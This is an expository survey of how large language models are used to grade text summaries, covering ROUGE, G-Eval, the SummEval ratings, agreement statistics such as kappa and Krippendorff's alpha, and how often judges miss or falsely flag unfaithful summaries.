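# Reliability of large language models as judges of summaries: hallucination, prompt sensitivity and model-version drift

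## How a language model is asked to judge a summary

To use a large language model as a judge, someone gives it a text with grading instructions and records its grade. Researchers use such judges to compare summarization systems, and companies use them to check the summaries their products generate. The model usually receives the original document, called the source, and a summary of it. It returns a number, a preference between two summaries, or a yes-or-no answer on whether the summary is faithful, meaning that the source supports everything in the summary.

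Model grading costs far less than human grading. In *Human-like Summarization Evaluation with ChatGPT*, Gao, Ruan and colleagues (2023) put the cost of scoring 1,600 summaries with ChatGPT at $3.20, against about $60 for one human annotator working five hours. The saving is only useful if the grades reflect the quality of the summaries, and a model's grades can change even when the summaries stay the same. Judging how reliable the grades are takes some knowledge of how researchers prompt the model and which statistics they use to check its answers.

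### Why counting shared words was not enough

For most of the past two decades, the standard automatic score for a summary was ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin presented in *ROUGE* (2004). A person first writes a good summary, called the reference. A program then counts the units that the reference and the system's summary share: single words for ROUGE-1, pairs of neighbouring words for ROUGE-2, and the longest sequence of words in the same order for ROUGE-L. The recall form of ROUGE divides this count by the number of units in the reference, so the score runs from 0 to 1.

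Scoring a summary by its word overlap with a reference works tolerably for extractive systems, which copy whole sentences from the source, because there are few correct answers. Abstractive systems write their own sentences, and *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) points out that countless different summaries can be equally good. Suppose the reference is "The company closed its Leeds factory in May." The summary "The company opened its Leeds factory in May" matches seven of the eight words, for a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.88, but reverses the important fact. "In May the firm shut its Leeds plant" is correct and scores 0.63. On word pairs the gap widens, to 0.71 against 0.29. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) makes the same point with a correct summary that loses marks for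 using synonyms.

Language models have made this problem worse because they paraphrase freely. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) found that ROUGE and a similar metric, BLEU, had weak or even negative correlations with human judgement on most of its datasets. On patents, however, ROUGE-1 matched human judgement fairly well, which the study attributes to the constraints of the domain. Human-written references have also become a poor standard for comparison. In the human ratings that *References Matter* (2025) collected, summaries by language models typically scored higher than those written by people. Where that holds, metrics based on similarity to the reference reward summaries for resembling the worse text.

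A language model can judge a summary without a reference summary, using criteria written in ordinary sentences. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) describes such judges as better than overlap metrics at capturing meaning and less affected by paraphrase, although in its experiments they also favoured machine-written summaries over human ones. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. Fewer than 1% used a language model as a judge before 2023, and 46% did in 2025, while the share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%.

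About 95% of the papers still report automatic metrics, with ROUGE prominent among them, and papers that use a model judge are somewhat more likely than others to include human evaluation. Model judges have therefore not simply replaced the other methods. But only 37% of the 679 papers with a model judge explicitly checked it against human judgements.

### Three kinds of question

Nearly all judging prompts for summaries ask for a pointwise score, a pairwise comparison or a binary faithfulness label. Gao and colleagues tried all three on ChatGPT with prompts of a few lines each. Their pointwise prompt, in paraphrase:

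> Here is a news article and a summary of it. Grade the summary for relevance, faithfulness, fluency and coherence, giving each a whole number from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent).

Other researchers ask the model to judge one criterion at a time, or to give reasons. Shen and colleagues had the model write a one-sentence reason before its score. Because such reasons do not always make sense, they also tried a multiple-choice version, where each grade has a fixed description and the model only picks a letter. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, instead asked for a score from 1 to 10 followed by a rationale. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so a reason can influence the score only if it comes first.

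A pairwise prompt asks for no number at all:

> Here is a news article with two summaries, 0 and 1. Which is better? Name it and leave out any explanation.

Shen and colleagues allowed a tie as a third answer and ran every comparison twice, swapping the positions of the summaries. The prompt in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) adds that a good summary is precise and concise, but not overly specific.

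Pairwise comparison takes many model calls when there are many systems. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, so comparing every pair on 100 articles, in both orders, takes 13,200 calls for each criterion, while pointwise scoring takes 1,200. Shen and colleagues, who had twelve systems and a limited budget, compared only eleven pairs. A change in the judge can also affect the two formats differently. If a judge becomes half a point harsher on everything, all its pointwise scores fall, but its pairwise verdicts may not change.

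The binary prompt concerns faithfulness only:

> Here is an article and one sentence from a summary of it. Does the article back up the sentence? Reply yes or no.

In *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023), Luo and colleagues asked about the summary as a whole, once with a plain yes-or-no question and once with step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The result depends on whether the question is about individual sentences or the whole summary. A five-sentence summary with one false sentence is 80% faithful if the score is the share of supported sentences, but unfaithful if one error is enough to fail it. Some prompts ask whether the summary is consistent and others ask whether it contains an inconsistency, so anyone who pools yes-or-no labels from several studies has to flip some of them.

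### SummEval, the common test set

Researchers test a judge on summaries that people have already graded. They most often use SummEval, which Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) built from the CNN/DailyMail collection of news articles. It contains 1,600 summaries, one from each of 16 systems for each of 100 randomly chosen articles. (Some later papers use a release with 1,700 rows, from 17 systems.) The systems date from 2017 to 2019, before today's language models. Some copy sentences from the article and others write their own.

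Human graders gave every summary a whole number from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

- *Coherence* is the quality of the sentences taken together: whether they build up into an organised account of the topic or are a heap of related facts.
- *Consistency* is factual agreement with the article. A consistent summary contains only statements that follow from the source, which is the property that other work calls faithfulness.
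- *Fluency* is the quality of the individual sentences, such as their grammar and formatting.
- *Relevance* is the choice of content. The summary should keep what is important and leave out repetition and excess detail.

Five crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated each summary, as did three experts who had written papers or a thesis on summarization. Both panels had the same instructions and saw an article's summaries in groups of five, with the reference summary in every group as a common point of comparison. In a second round, the experts reviewed scores that differed by more than two points and could see what the others had given. Their agreement rose, though some of that rise may come from experts moving towards each other's scores. The two panels' average ratings hardly correlate, and most later studies use the expert ratings.

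"Tested on SummEval" can therefore mean several things, and papers also differ in how they question the model. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) compared how different papers asked a model to judge fluency. One reused the original definition but labelled the bottom of the scale "disfluency", a term for a speech disorder; another wrote its own definition; a third gave none. The scales ran from 1 to 3, from 1 to 10 and from 1 to 100. The human graders had seen five summaries side by side, whereas the models saw one or two. So a model's correlation with the human scores reflects both its quality as a judge and the differences between what it was asked and what the humans were asked.

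### G-Eval, step by step

G-Eval (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known method for pointwise judging. It begins with a prompt that describes the task and defines a single criterion. For coherence, the prompt uses SummEval's definition.

Next, the model writes its own grading procedure. The researchers add the line "Evaluation Steps:" to the prompt and let the model continue. For coherence, it wrote three steps: read the article and find the main points, compare the summary with them and check that it presents them in a clear and logical order, and assign a score from 1 to 5. The model writes the steps from the criterion before it receives any summary, so the same steps can be used for the whole test set.

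For the grading itself, the researchers then join the task description, the criterion, the steps, the article and the summary into one long prompt. The prompt ends with a form that has one blank, "Coherence:", where the model enters its grade.

One could stop there and take the digit as the score. Liu and colleagues noticed two drawbacks. A single digit, often 3, tends to dominate, and models give whole numbers even when the prompt asks for decimals, so a great many summaries end up level. Their remedy uses the fact that a language model does not simply pick a digit. It first computes a probability for every possible next token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the digits 1 to 5 are among them. G-Eval takes the average of the digits, weighted by these probabilities:

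score = Σ p(s) × s, summed over s = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5

Suppose the model gives one summary a probability of 0.7 for a score of 3 and 0.3 for a 4, and another summary 0.7 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 2. Taking the most likely score rates both summaries 3, but weighting each score by its probability gives 3.3 for the first and 2.7 for the second.

The five probabilities may not add up to 1, because the model can give some probability to other tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which still teaches the method as standard, therefore divides each one by their sum. In practice, this correction can be tiny. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) applied this kind of scoring to openly available Qwen2.5 models, whose probabilities anyone can read directly, and the probabilities of the five digits always added up to at least 0.9997.

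GPT-4's token probabilities were not available in 2023, so Liu and colleagues estimated them by asking the same question 20 times at temperature 1, which keeps the model's choice of words random. For example, twelve 3s and eight 4s give p(3) = 0.6 and p(4) = 0.4, so the score is 3.4, the mean of the 20 answers. With that split, sampling error gives the score a standard error of about 0.11 points, enough to reverse the order of two summaries of nearly equal quality.

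On SummEval, G-Eval with GPT-4 reached an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 with the human scores. (Spearman's correlation compares two rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.) On the same test, ROUGE-1 reached 0.192 and UniEval, an earlier evaluator built on a smaller language model, reached 0.474. Because the 0.514 describes a 2023 model on summaries from 2019 and before, it is now less informative than the comparisons between setups. Without the self-written steps, GPT-4 still reached 0.500, and a bare request for scores from 1 to 5, with no steps or definitions, reached 0.479. The full prompt with the older GPT-3.5 reached only 0.401, so the choice of model mattered much more than the elaborate prompt. Liu and colleagues warned that constant updates to the models might make results inconsistent between versions.

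### Reliability and validity

A correlation of 0.514 does not show why the judge and the humans differ. The judge might be erratic, or it might be consistently measuring something else. The social sciences distinguish these cases as problems of reliability and validity, terms that Chehbouni and colleagues apply to model judges. Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when repeated under conditions that should not affect it, and random error lowers it. Systematic error lowers validity, which is how well a measurement captures what it is meant to measure.

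A judge can be highly reliable without being valid. One that gave every summary a 4 would be perfectly consistent, on any day and under any wording of the prompt, but it would measure nothing. A constant score can even look accurate. In SummEval, the experts' average score for consistency is above 4.6 for 14 of the 17 sets of system summaries that Fabbri and colleagues list. A judge that always answered 5 would therefore be within 0.4 points of the experts' average on those 14 sets, even though it couldn't tell a faithful summary from an invented one.

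Human graders can have the same problem in a less obvious form. Narayanan calculates that the average coherence scores from SummEval's experts have a reliability of 0.79 and those from the crowd workers 0.83, where 1 would mean no random error. But the two sets of averages correlate at only 0.04, so the two groups cannot both be measuring coherence, even though each is consistent.

Random error in a judge's scores weakens their correlation with everything else. In classical measurement theory, that correlation cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the scores' reliability, so a judge with a reliability of 0.64 has a ceiling of 0.8, even against perfect labels. Repeating a judgement is therefore an easy way to show that a judge is bad, but showing that a judge is good requires outside evidence. That evidence is normally agreement with human labels, so its strength depends on the quality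 of the labels.

### Measures of agreement

*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same summaries, pair by pair. A pair is concordant if the judge and the humans put the same summary ahead, and discordant if they disagree. In its simplest form, tau is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant ones, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1, and without ties a tau of 0.5 means the judge and the humans agree on the order of three quarters of the pairs.

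Ties complicate Kendall's tau. If humans score four summaries 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the judge scores them 3, 2, 4 and 4, then four of the six pairs are concordant, one is discordant, and the judge ties one. Simple tau is 3/6, or 0.50. The common variant tau-b shrinks the denominator to allow for ties and gives 0.55, so a judge can raise its tau-b slightly by giving summaries equal scores. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4's whole-number scores had a higher tau (0.446) than its weighted scores (0.418), although the weighted scores had the higher Spearman correlation. They attributed the higher tau to ties.

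The correlation also depends on whether it ranks summaries or systems. A summary-level correlation compares the summaries of each article, then averages the results over articles. A system-level correlation averages each system's scores over all the articles, then ranks the systems, which cancels much of the noise. For ChatGPT's fluency scores on SummEval, Gao and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.42 at summary level and 0.89 at system level. A judge like that can rank systems well and still be a poor guide to any one summary. Neither correlation measures severity, meaning how harshly a judge scores on average, so a judge that scores every summary exactly one point below the humans has a perfect tau.

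*Cohen's kappa* is for two raters who sort items into categories, such as faithful and unfaithful. It asks how much better they agree than they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Its correction for chance is severe when one label is much more common than the other. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives an example with two raters who each choose the same label 95% of the time. If that label is "faithful", by chance alone both would choose "faithful" for 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 of the summaries and "unfaithful" for 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so chance agreement is 0.905. If they actually agree on 90% of the summaries, kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05.

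Two raters can agree on 90% of summaries and still agree less often than chance would predict. If each rater flags five out of 100 summaries as unfaithful and they disagree on ten, they have flagged none of the same summaries and agree only on the 90 that neither flagged.

*Krippendorff's alpha* applies the same idea to disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among the items. In the example, alpha is also −0.05. Unlike Cohen's kappa, it works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The user chooses how to measure the distance between two grades. Nominal distance treats all mismatches the same, which suits yes-or-no labels. Interval distance squares the difference, so a mismatch between 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between 4 and 5. Ordinal distance uses only the order of the grades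 and how often each occurs. By convention, an alpha of 0.8 counts as good agreement.

Alpha can also measure self-agreement, which is how much one judge agrees with itself over identical calls. Haldar and Hockenmaier use it this way, treating each run as a separate rater. Alpha is undefined for the judge that always answers 4, because the observed and expected disagreement are both zero.

*Balanced accuracy* compares a judge's binary labels with labels treated as correct, usually human ones. It averages the share of unfaithful summaries that the judge catches and the share of faithful ones that it passes. On a set where 95% of the summaries are faithful, a judge that passes everything has an ordinary accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing.

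## Human ratings of summaries and how closely judges match them

SummEval's three experts agree much more about consistency than about relevance. Haldar and Hockenmaier calculated Krippendorff's alpha from the experts' ratings as 0.798 for consistency, 0.588 for fluency and 0.398 for relevance. Narayanan calculated about 0.55 for coherence. Two careful readers can usually agree on whether an article contains a fact, but which facts belong in a summary is partly a matter of taste.

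These figures describe experts who had already seen each other's scores, which a judge scoring summaries alone cannot do. After the first round of rating, the experts' alpha over all criteria was 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49, and Fabbri and colleagues considered both values unacceptable. The second round raised the experts' alpha to 0.71. *LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) reports a similar rise, from 0.70 to 0.86, after three raters discussed every score that differed by two points or more until they were at most one point apart.

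The crowd workers' alphas are nearly the same on every criterion, between 0.48 and 0.51. Agreement between crowd workers and experts is much lower. Haldar and Hockenmaier's highest value was 0.247, for relevance. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared the median expert score with the median crowd score and found only 0.06 for relevance, 0.02 for coherence and negative values for the other two criteria. The two calculations use different releases of the data and combine the ratings differently, which may explain why their results differ.

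The crowd workers' scores did not reflect the difference between good and bad systems. Narayanan measured how much of the variation in each group's average scores depends on the system that wrote the summary. It was 18% to 34% for the experts, depending on the criterion, and about 1% for the crowd, which is what chance would produce. The article accounted for 11% to 16% of the variation in the crowd's scores, against about 6% by chance. The crowd workers apparently reacted to something that all 16 summaries of an article have in common, though it is unclear what. Their overall scores also hardly correlate with the experts' overall scores (0.07), so they were not simply giving a general impression of quality on all four criteria.

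Agreement between raters depends on who they are and what task they are given. *LongEval* (2023) tested people on finding errors that researchers had planted in summaries. Experienced crowd workers were right 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.15, while freelancers with professional writing experience were right 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. Asking a narrower question can also raise agreement. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022), annotators checked summaries for small units of content instead of grading them on a scale, and their alpha was 0.76.

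### What it means to match humans

How closely a judge matches human ratings can depend heavily on who gave the ratings. Narayanan's largest judge, a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion parameters, had correlations of 0.43 to 0.61 with SummEval's experts but only 0.03 to 0.07 with its crowd workers. From the smallest judge to the largest, the average correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.55 with the experts but never exceeded 0.053 with the crowd. The experts' scores predict the crowd's no better than the judge's do, so the low correlations with the crowd can't be attributed to the judge.

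How far the human raters agree with each other also matters. If two people give a summary different yes-or-no labels, any third label, even a random one, will match one of them. A judge with no skill can therefore seem as good as a human on disputed summaries.

Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, looked for this effect by grouping SummEval's summaries by how closely the experts agreed. Over the whole set, their Mistral Large 2 judge had an alpha of 0.49 with the experts' median score for coherence, not far below the 0.55 among the experts. But where all three experts gave different scores (21% of the summaries), the judge's alpha was 0.55 and the experts' was 0.19. Where all three gave the same score (12%), the judge's alpha was only 0.35.

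The judge ranked the summaries with unanimous human ratings slightly more accurately than the full set, with a Spearman correlation of 0.62 against 0.56, even though its alpha on them was low. Its problem was how it used the scale. It never gave a 1 and rarely gave a 5, although the experts' median was 5 for about a quarter of the summaries. Human disagreement can therefore make a judge look more reliable than it is, but a low alpha on the unanimous cases doesn't necessarily mean that the judge ranked them poorly.

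### Whether one false sentence makes a summary unfaithful

Faithfulness ought to be easier to label than coherence because, by the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. But most benchmarks record only one human label per summary, and the annotators may have accepted summaries that were mostly right. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested four benchmarks for this leniency.

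Zhang and colleagues had five openly available models label each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), then took both the minimum and the mean of the labels for each summary. The minimum follows the strict definition, since a single 0 makes the result 0, while the mean gives partial credit. For a three-sentence summary with one error, the minimum is 0 and the mean is 0.67. They then calculated each result's Pearson correlation with the human labels, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Strict annotators' labels should correlate more strongly with the minimum, so if the mean correlates at least as strongly, the annotators were probably more lenient than the definition.

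The difference can be small even in ideal conditions. Assume that a summary has M sentences, that each is faithful with probability p, independently of the others, and that the judge makes no mistakes. With strict annotators, the minimum then has a correlation of exactly 1 with the human label. The correlation ρ of the mean is given by

ρ² = M p^(M−1) / (1 + p + … + p^(M−1))

For three sentences and p = 0.9, ρ is 0.95.

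A judge's mistakes affect the minimum more than the mean. One false alarm turns the minimum of a faithful summary from 1 to 0 but lowers the mean of three sentences by a third. If the judge in the same example gets 10% of the sentences wrong, the correlations fall to 0.586 for the minimum and 0.592 for the mean. The mean now has the higher correlation even though the annotators are perfectly strict, so the test works only if the judge's error rate is below some threshold.

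To estimate the error rates, Zhang and colleagues labelled the sentences of 25 summaries from each benchmark. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences, and the worst, Llama 3.1 8B, on up to 29%. Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and found that the other two benchmarks needed none, so every judge passed. But the thresholds depend on the share of sentences that are faithful, which they also estimated from those 25 summaries. In the three-sentence example, where the share is 90%, the threshold would be just under 9%, and even Qwen3-32B would fail.

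As a second check, they looked for summaries that humans had labeled "faithful" but that contained at least one sentence the judges rejected. If all five judges flagged a sentence in such a summary, one of the researchers compared it with the source.

| Benchmark | Contents | Judges whose mean matched human labels better | "Faithful" texts flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences found unfaithful on review |
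|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 1,017 news summaries | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 644 texts, mostly answers to questions | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 563 summaries, many of long documents | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 20,000 news summaries | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The two benchmarks with unanimous results are not the best guides to how people label summaries. AggreFact-Other is mostly text other than summaries, and the researchers discarded 54% of their sentence labels because the software that split the text into sentences produced so many fragments. Half of HaluEval is the articles' reference summaries, which its makers counted as faithful, so its labels seem to reflect how they built the benchmark more than how annotators weighed one bad sentence against several good ones.

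The correlations on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm are inconclusive, because most of the differences between mean and minimum are well within the margin of error. A simulation by Zhang and colleagues suggests that small differences don't prove that annotators were strict, since the mean would lead by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN even if 60% of the labels came from lenient annotators.

The manual review is more convincing. It found real errors in summaries that people had labelled faithful, and it probably missed others, because all five judges had to flag an error first. For news summaries in AggreFact-CNN, though, this happened with only 2% of the "faithful" labels. The reviewers were also the study's authors, and they labelled only the flagged sentences, so they knew the judges had rejected each one.

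Zhang and colleagues repeated the test within single sentences, using two datasets with a human label for each sentence. A language model split each sentence into small claims, about five on average, and the judges checked each claim. The mean matched the human labels better in all ten combinations of judge and dataset. One sentence that people had labeled faithful cited Resolution 20-0386 where the source had 21-0386. Another called a vote unanimous where the source had "the ayes have it". However, the researchers reviewed 20 such cases and confirmed only nine, so mistakes by the models may account for part of the pattern.

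If annotators forgive small errors, agreement with their labels is a misleading way to choose a faithfulness judge. When they label a ten-sentence summary "faithful" despite one wrong number, a judge that misses the error scores higher than one that correctly rejects the summary.

### Agreement between judges and experts

Haldar and Hockenmaier tested Llama 3.1 70B, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3-32B as judges against SummEval's experts. The highest alpha was 0.726, for consistency. This is below the conventional threshold of 0.8 but not far from the experts' agreement with each other. For fluency, agreement was poor and in some cases negative.

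Comparing judges with humans fairly requires measuring both in the same way. Haldar and colleagues therefore compared each expert with the median of the other two, and two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, with the median of all three experts. A median of three ratings is less noisy than a median of two and so easier to match, which gives the judges a slight advantage.

| Criterion | One expert against the other two (average) | Gemma 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Crowd workers' median |
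|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Consistency | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.55 | −0.35 |
| Fluency | 0.57 | −0.38 | −0.19 | −0.39 |
| Relevance | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.06 |

On relevance, the judges agree with the experts at least as well as the experts agree with one another, partly because the experts agree so little. On consistency, where the experts agree most, both judges clearly fall short of that level of agreement.

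The judges' alpha for fluency was negative because they scored far too harshly, not because they preferred badly written summaries. The experts' median was 5 for 86% of the summaries, but Gemma 3 gave the same score as the experts only 13% of the time and Qwen 3.5 only 25%. Both judges still put the summaries in roughly the right order, though not very accurately. Kendall's tau-b with the expert ratings was 0.25 for Gemma 3 and 0.30 for Qwen 3.5.

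A judge can get a negative alpha just by scoring more harshly than the experts. If experts give nine summaries a 5 and one a 4, and the judge gives the same nine a 3 and the last one a 2, the judge ranks the summaries exactly as the experts do. But each of its scores is two points below the experts' score, a larger gap than is typical between two scores drawn at random from all 20, so alpha with interval distance is −0.74.

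Haldar and colleagues suspect that their instructions contributed to the harshness. The prompt reserved a 5 for summaries with no formatting problems, and SummEval's summaries are entirely in lower case. The human experts evidently overlooked the missing capitals.

The models' internal activity also contained better information about fluency than their scores did. Haldar and colleagues trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict the expert rating from a model's internal activity just before it gave its score. On 320 summaries held out from training, the probes' alphas for fluency were 0.56 and 0.60. Some of that gain comes from learning how the experts use the scale, but the probes still did better when the researchers adjusted the judges' ordinary scores to the expert ratings in the same way. The test may somewhat overstate the probes' performance, because summaries of the same articles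 and from the same systems appeared in both the training and the test data.

### Are judges worse on better summaries?

SummEval's systems are old, and summaries have improved since. An early study of ChatGPT and GPT-4 by Shen and colleagues suggested that judges might become less useful as summaries improve. The study used two scoring prompts, one that asked for a reason before the score and one that was multiple-choice, to examine whether the judge's agreement with the experts depended on the quality of the summarization system.

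For each system i, they took the average human score over its N = 100 summaries as its quality, Q_i. They then calculated P_i, the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores for those summaries. The "meta-correlation" M compares the two across all k = 12 systems:

Q_i = (1/N) Σ human score of summary j, summed over j = 1, …, N

P_i = correlation of the judge's scores with the human scores for system i

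M = correlation of (Q_1, …, Q_k) with (P_1, …, P_k)

An M of zero means that the judge's agreement with humans is about the same for good and bad systems. A negative M means that agreement falls as the systems improve.

With Spearman's correlation and the prompt that asked for a reason first, ChatGPT's M was −0.81 for consistency, −0.75 for fluency and close to zero for coherence. GPT-4 did no better overall. Its M was −0.84 for fluency, −0.96 for relevance and −0.60 for consistency, though the consistency figure was only −0.24 with Kendall's tau. Shen and colleagues concluded that judges became less reliable as summaries got better, and that these judges could not yet replace human evaluators.

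The human scores may explain some of this. Several of the better systems average more than 4.9 out of 5 for consistency, so nearly all their summaries have the top score and there is little variation for a judge to match. Even a judge equally accurate on every system would tend to have a lower P_i for these. This explanation is less convincing for relevance, where the best system averages only about 4.3 and GPT-4's M was most negative. With just 12 systems, though, a few unusual ones can change M considerably.

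The newer results of Haldar and colleagues bear on the question only indirectly, because they did not calculate M. Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 ranked summaries worst on fluency, where the experts found little to criticise. But the experts also gave about 90% of summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and there the judges' tau-b was 0.39 and 0.38, not much lower than for coherence. High human scores therefore don't always go with poor ranking, at least for these judges. Both are open models with about 27 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better. The summaries are still those of 2017 to 2019, so even the best of them provide little evidence of how a judge would handle the subtler faults of current systems.

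Shen and colleagues also proposed a warning sign that requires no human labels. They scored each system's summaries with both the reason-first prompt and the multiple-choice prompt, and correlated the two sets of scores. For consistency, ChatGPT generally agreed more with the experts on systems where the two prompts agreed more (a correlation of 0.69 for either prompt). For relevance, they found no significant relationship. Like M, the warning sign can mislead when all of a system's summaries are nearly equal in quality, because both kinds of agreement can then be low even if the judge is not at fault.

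### Ranking systems and scoring single summaries

The gap between summary-level and system-level agreement is also large in the experiments by Shen and colleagues. For single summaries, the Spearman correlation between ChatGPT's scores and the experts' was only 0.29 to 0.45, depending on the criterion. But when the researchers added up the results over 100 articles, ChatGPT picked the same winner as the experts in 58.5 of 66 pairs of systems, averaged over the four criteria. The best version of ROUGE matched the experts in about 45 pairs.

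Averaging a judge's scores over many summaries greatly reduces the error. If a judge is typically off by one point on a single summary, and its errors are independent, its average over 100 summaries will be off by about a tenth of a point. That is accurate enough to distinguish a system that deserves a 3 from one that deserves a 4.

LLM judges' agreement with experts may not be enough to rank two similar systems. On the 11 pairs whose human scores were closest, ChatGPT agreed with the experts on seven, or 6.5 when it compared the summaries directly. GPT-4 did no better, at 6.75. Guessing among the three possible outcomes (either system wins, or they tie) would get 3.7 right on average. The human ranking of such pairs can also be unreliable. For relevance, SummEval's experts gave BART an average of 4.25 and one version of Pegasus 4.26, a difference too small to show, from 100 articles, that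 Pegasus is better.

Errors that favour one system do not average out, however many summaries the judge scores. Narayanan found that which system wrote a summary accounted for 40% of the variation in the largest judge's scores, averaged over the four criteria, and 27% in the experts'. The judge distinguished more sharply between systems than the experts did. It may have been more consistent, or it may have scored some systems higher for a style that the experts cared less about. Summary length explains little of the judge's higher figure, which was still 37% after Narayanan removed the effect of length.

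Using a judge to approve or reject individual summaries is much riskier than using it to rank systems, because errors don't average out across summaries and the judge's severity directly affects which ones pass. A publisher that accepted only summaries Gemma 3 scored 5 for fluency would have rejected more than four-fifths of the summaries that SummEval's experts scored 5.

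## False claims and missed errors in a judge's verdicts

A publisher that screens single summaries with a judge needs every verdict to be right, and a verdict can fail in four ways. The judge can flag an error that isn't there, or pass one that is. It can reach the right verdict for a false reason. It can also credit the summary with something that only the source contains. Take this invented source:

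> The council voted on Tuesday to close the Elm Street library. The closure will save £200,000 a year. Councillor Reid called the decision a mistake.

| Failure | Summary | Judge's answer | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | The council voted to close the library. | Unfaithful: the source does not mention a vote. | The source's first sentence reports the vote. |
| Missed error | Closing the library will save £200,000 a month. | Faithful. | The saving is £200,000 a year. |
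| Right verdict, false rationale | Closing the library will save £200,000 a month. | Unfaithful: the source gives no figure for the saving. | The source does give a figure, for a year. |
| Source text credited to the summary | The council voted to close the library. | Relevance 5: the summary covers the vote, the saving and Reid's objection. | The summary covers only the vote. |

A judge hallucination is any statement in a verdict or rationale that the source or the summary does not support. All four answers qualify, including the one-word answer "Faithful". Most tests compare yes-or-no labels, so they detect only false alarms and missed errors and would count the answer with the false rationale as correct. Crediting the summary with source text mainly distorts scores for relevance or completeness, because a judge that fills gaps in the summary from the source won't notice them.

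### How many unfaithful summaries judges catch

FaithBench, a collection of 750 summaries with human annotations, is a hard test of whether judges can tell faithful summaries from unfaithful ones. It takes 75 articles from a hallucination leaderboard run by the company Vectara, each with summaries by ten language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its makers chose articles on which automatic detectors often disagreed, so judges should do worse on it than on ordinary articles. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe the three labels that annotators could give to a suspect passage:

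- *Unwanted* means that the passage contradicts the article or has no support.
- *Benign* means that the article does not contain the information but general knowledge supports it. An example would be "French president Emmanuel Macron" where the article gives only the name.
- *Questionable* means that the classification is unclear.

A benign addition makes a summary unfaithful under the strict definition, though few readers would object to it. Tamber and colleagues excluded benign and questionable summaries when they scored judges' accuracy. That left 599 summaries, 396 with unwanted content and 203 consistent with the article.

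With no examples in the prompt, the best judge was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its high-effort setting. Its balanced accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 65.9% for GPT-4o. On three other sets of summaries, GPT-4o scored 80% to 85% when it used the step-by-step prompt of Luo and colleagues.

Tamber and colleagues propose FaithJudge, a method that adds human annotations to the judge's prompt. For each summary being graded, the prompt includes the other nine summaries of the same article, with the annotators' labels, the faulty passages and the relevant parts of the source. With these annotated examples, o3-mini reached 84.0% and GPT-4o 79.5%, but the small Llama 3.1 8B did not improve.

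The judge that scored 84% therefore had a lot of human help. If three other models misread the same sentence of an article, the annotations point the judge to that sentence. A company that summarizes a new document has no such annotations, so 68.8% is the better guide to how o3-mini would perform without them, at least on difficult articles.

Even with the annotations, o3-mini missed 74 of the 396 unfaithful summaries (19%) and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 faithful ones (13%). When unfaithful summaries are rare, false alarms become a larger problem than missed errors. If 50 of 1,000 summaries were unfaithful, a judge with the same error rates would flag about 41 of them and 126 of the 950 faithful ones, so about three in four flags would be wrong. The false-alarm rate may well be lower on ordinary articles, but it would have to fall to about 4% for half of the flags to be right.

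The judge did not consistently pass or fail summaries in the intermediate categories. It passed 50 of the 84 benign summaries and 29 of the 67 questionable ones. Human annotators also agreed less on these categories.

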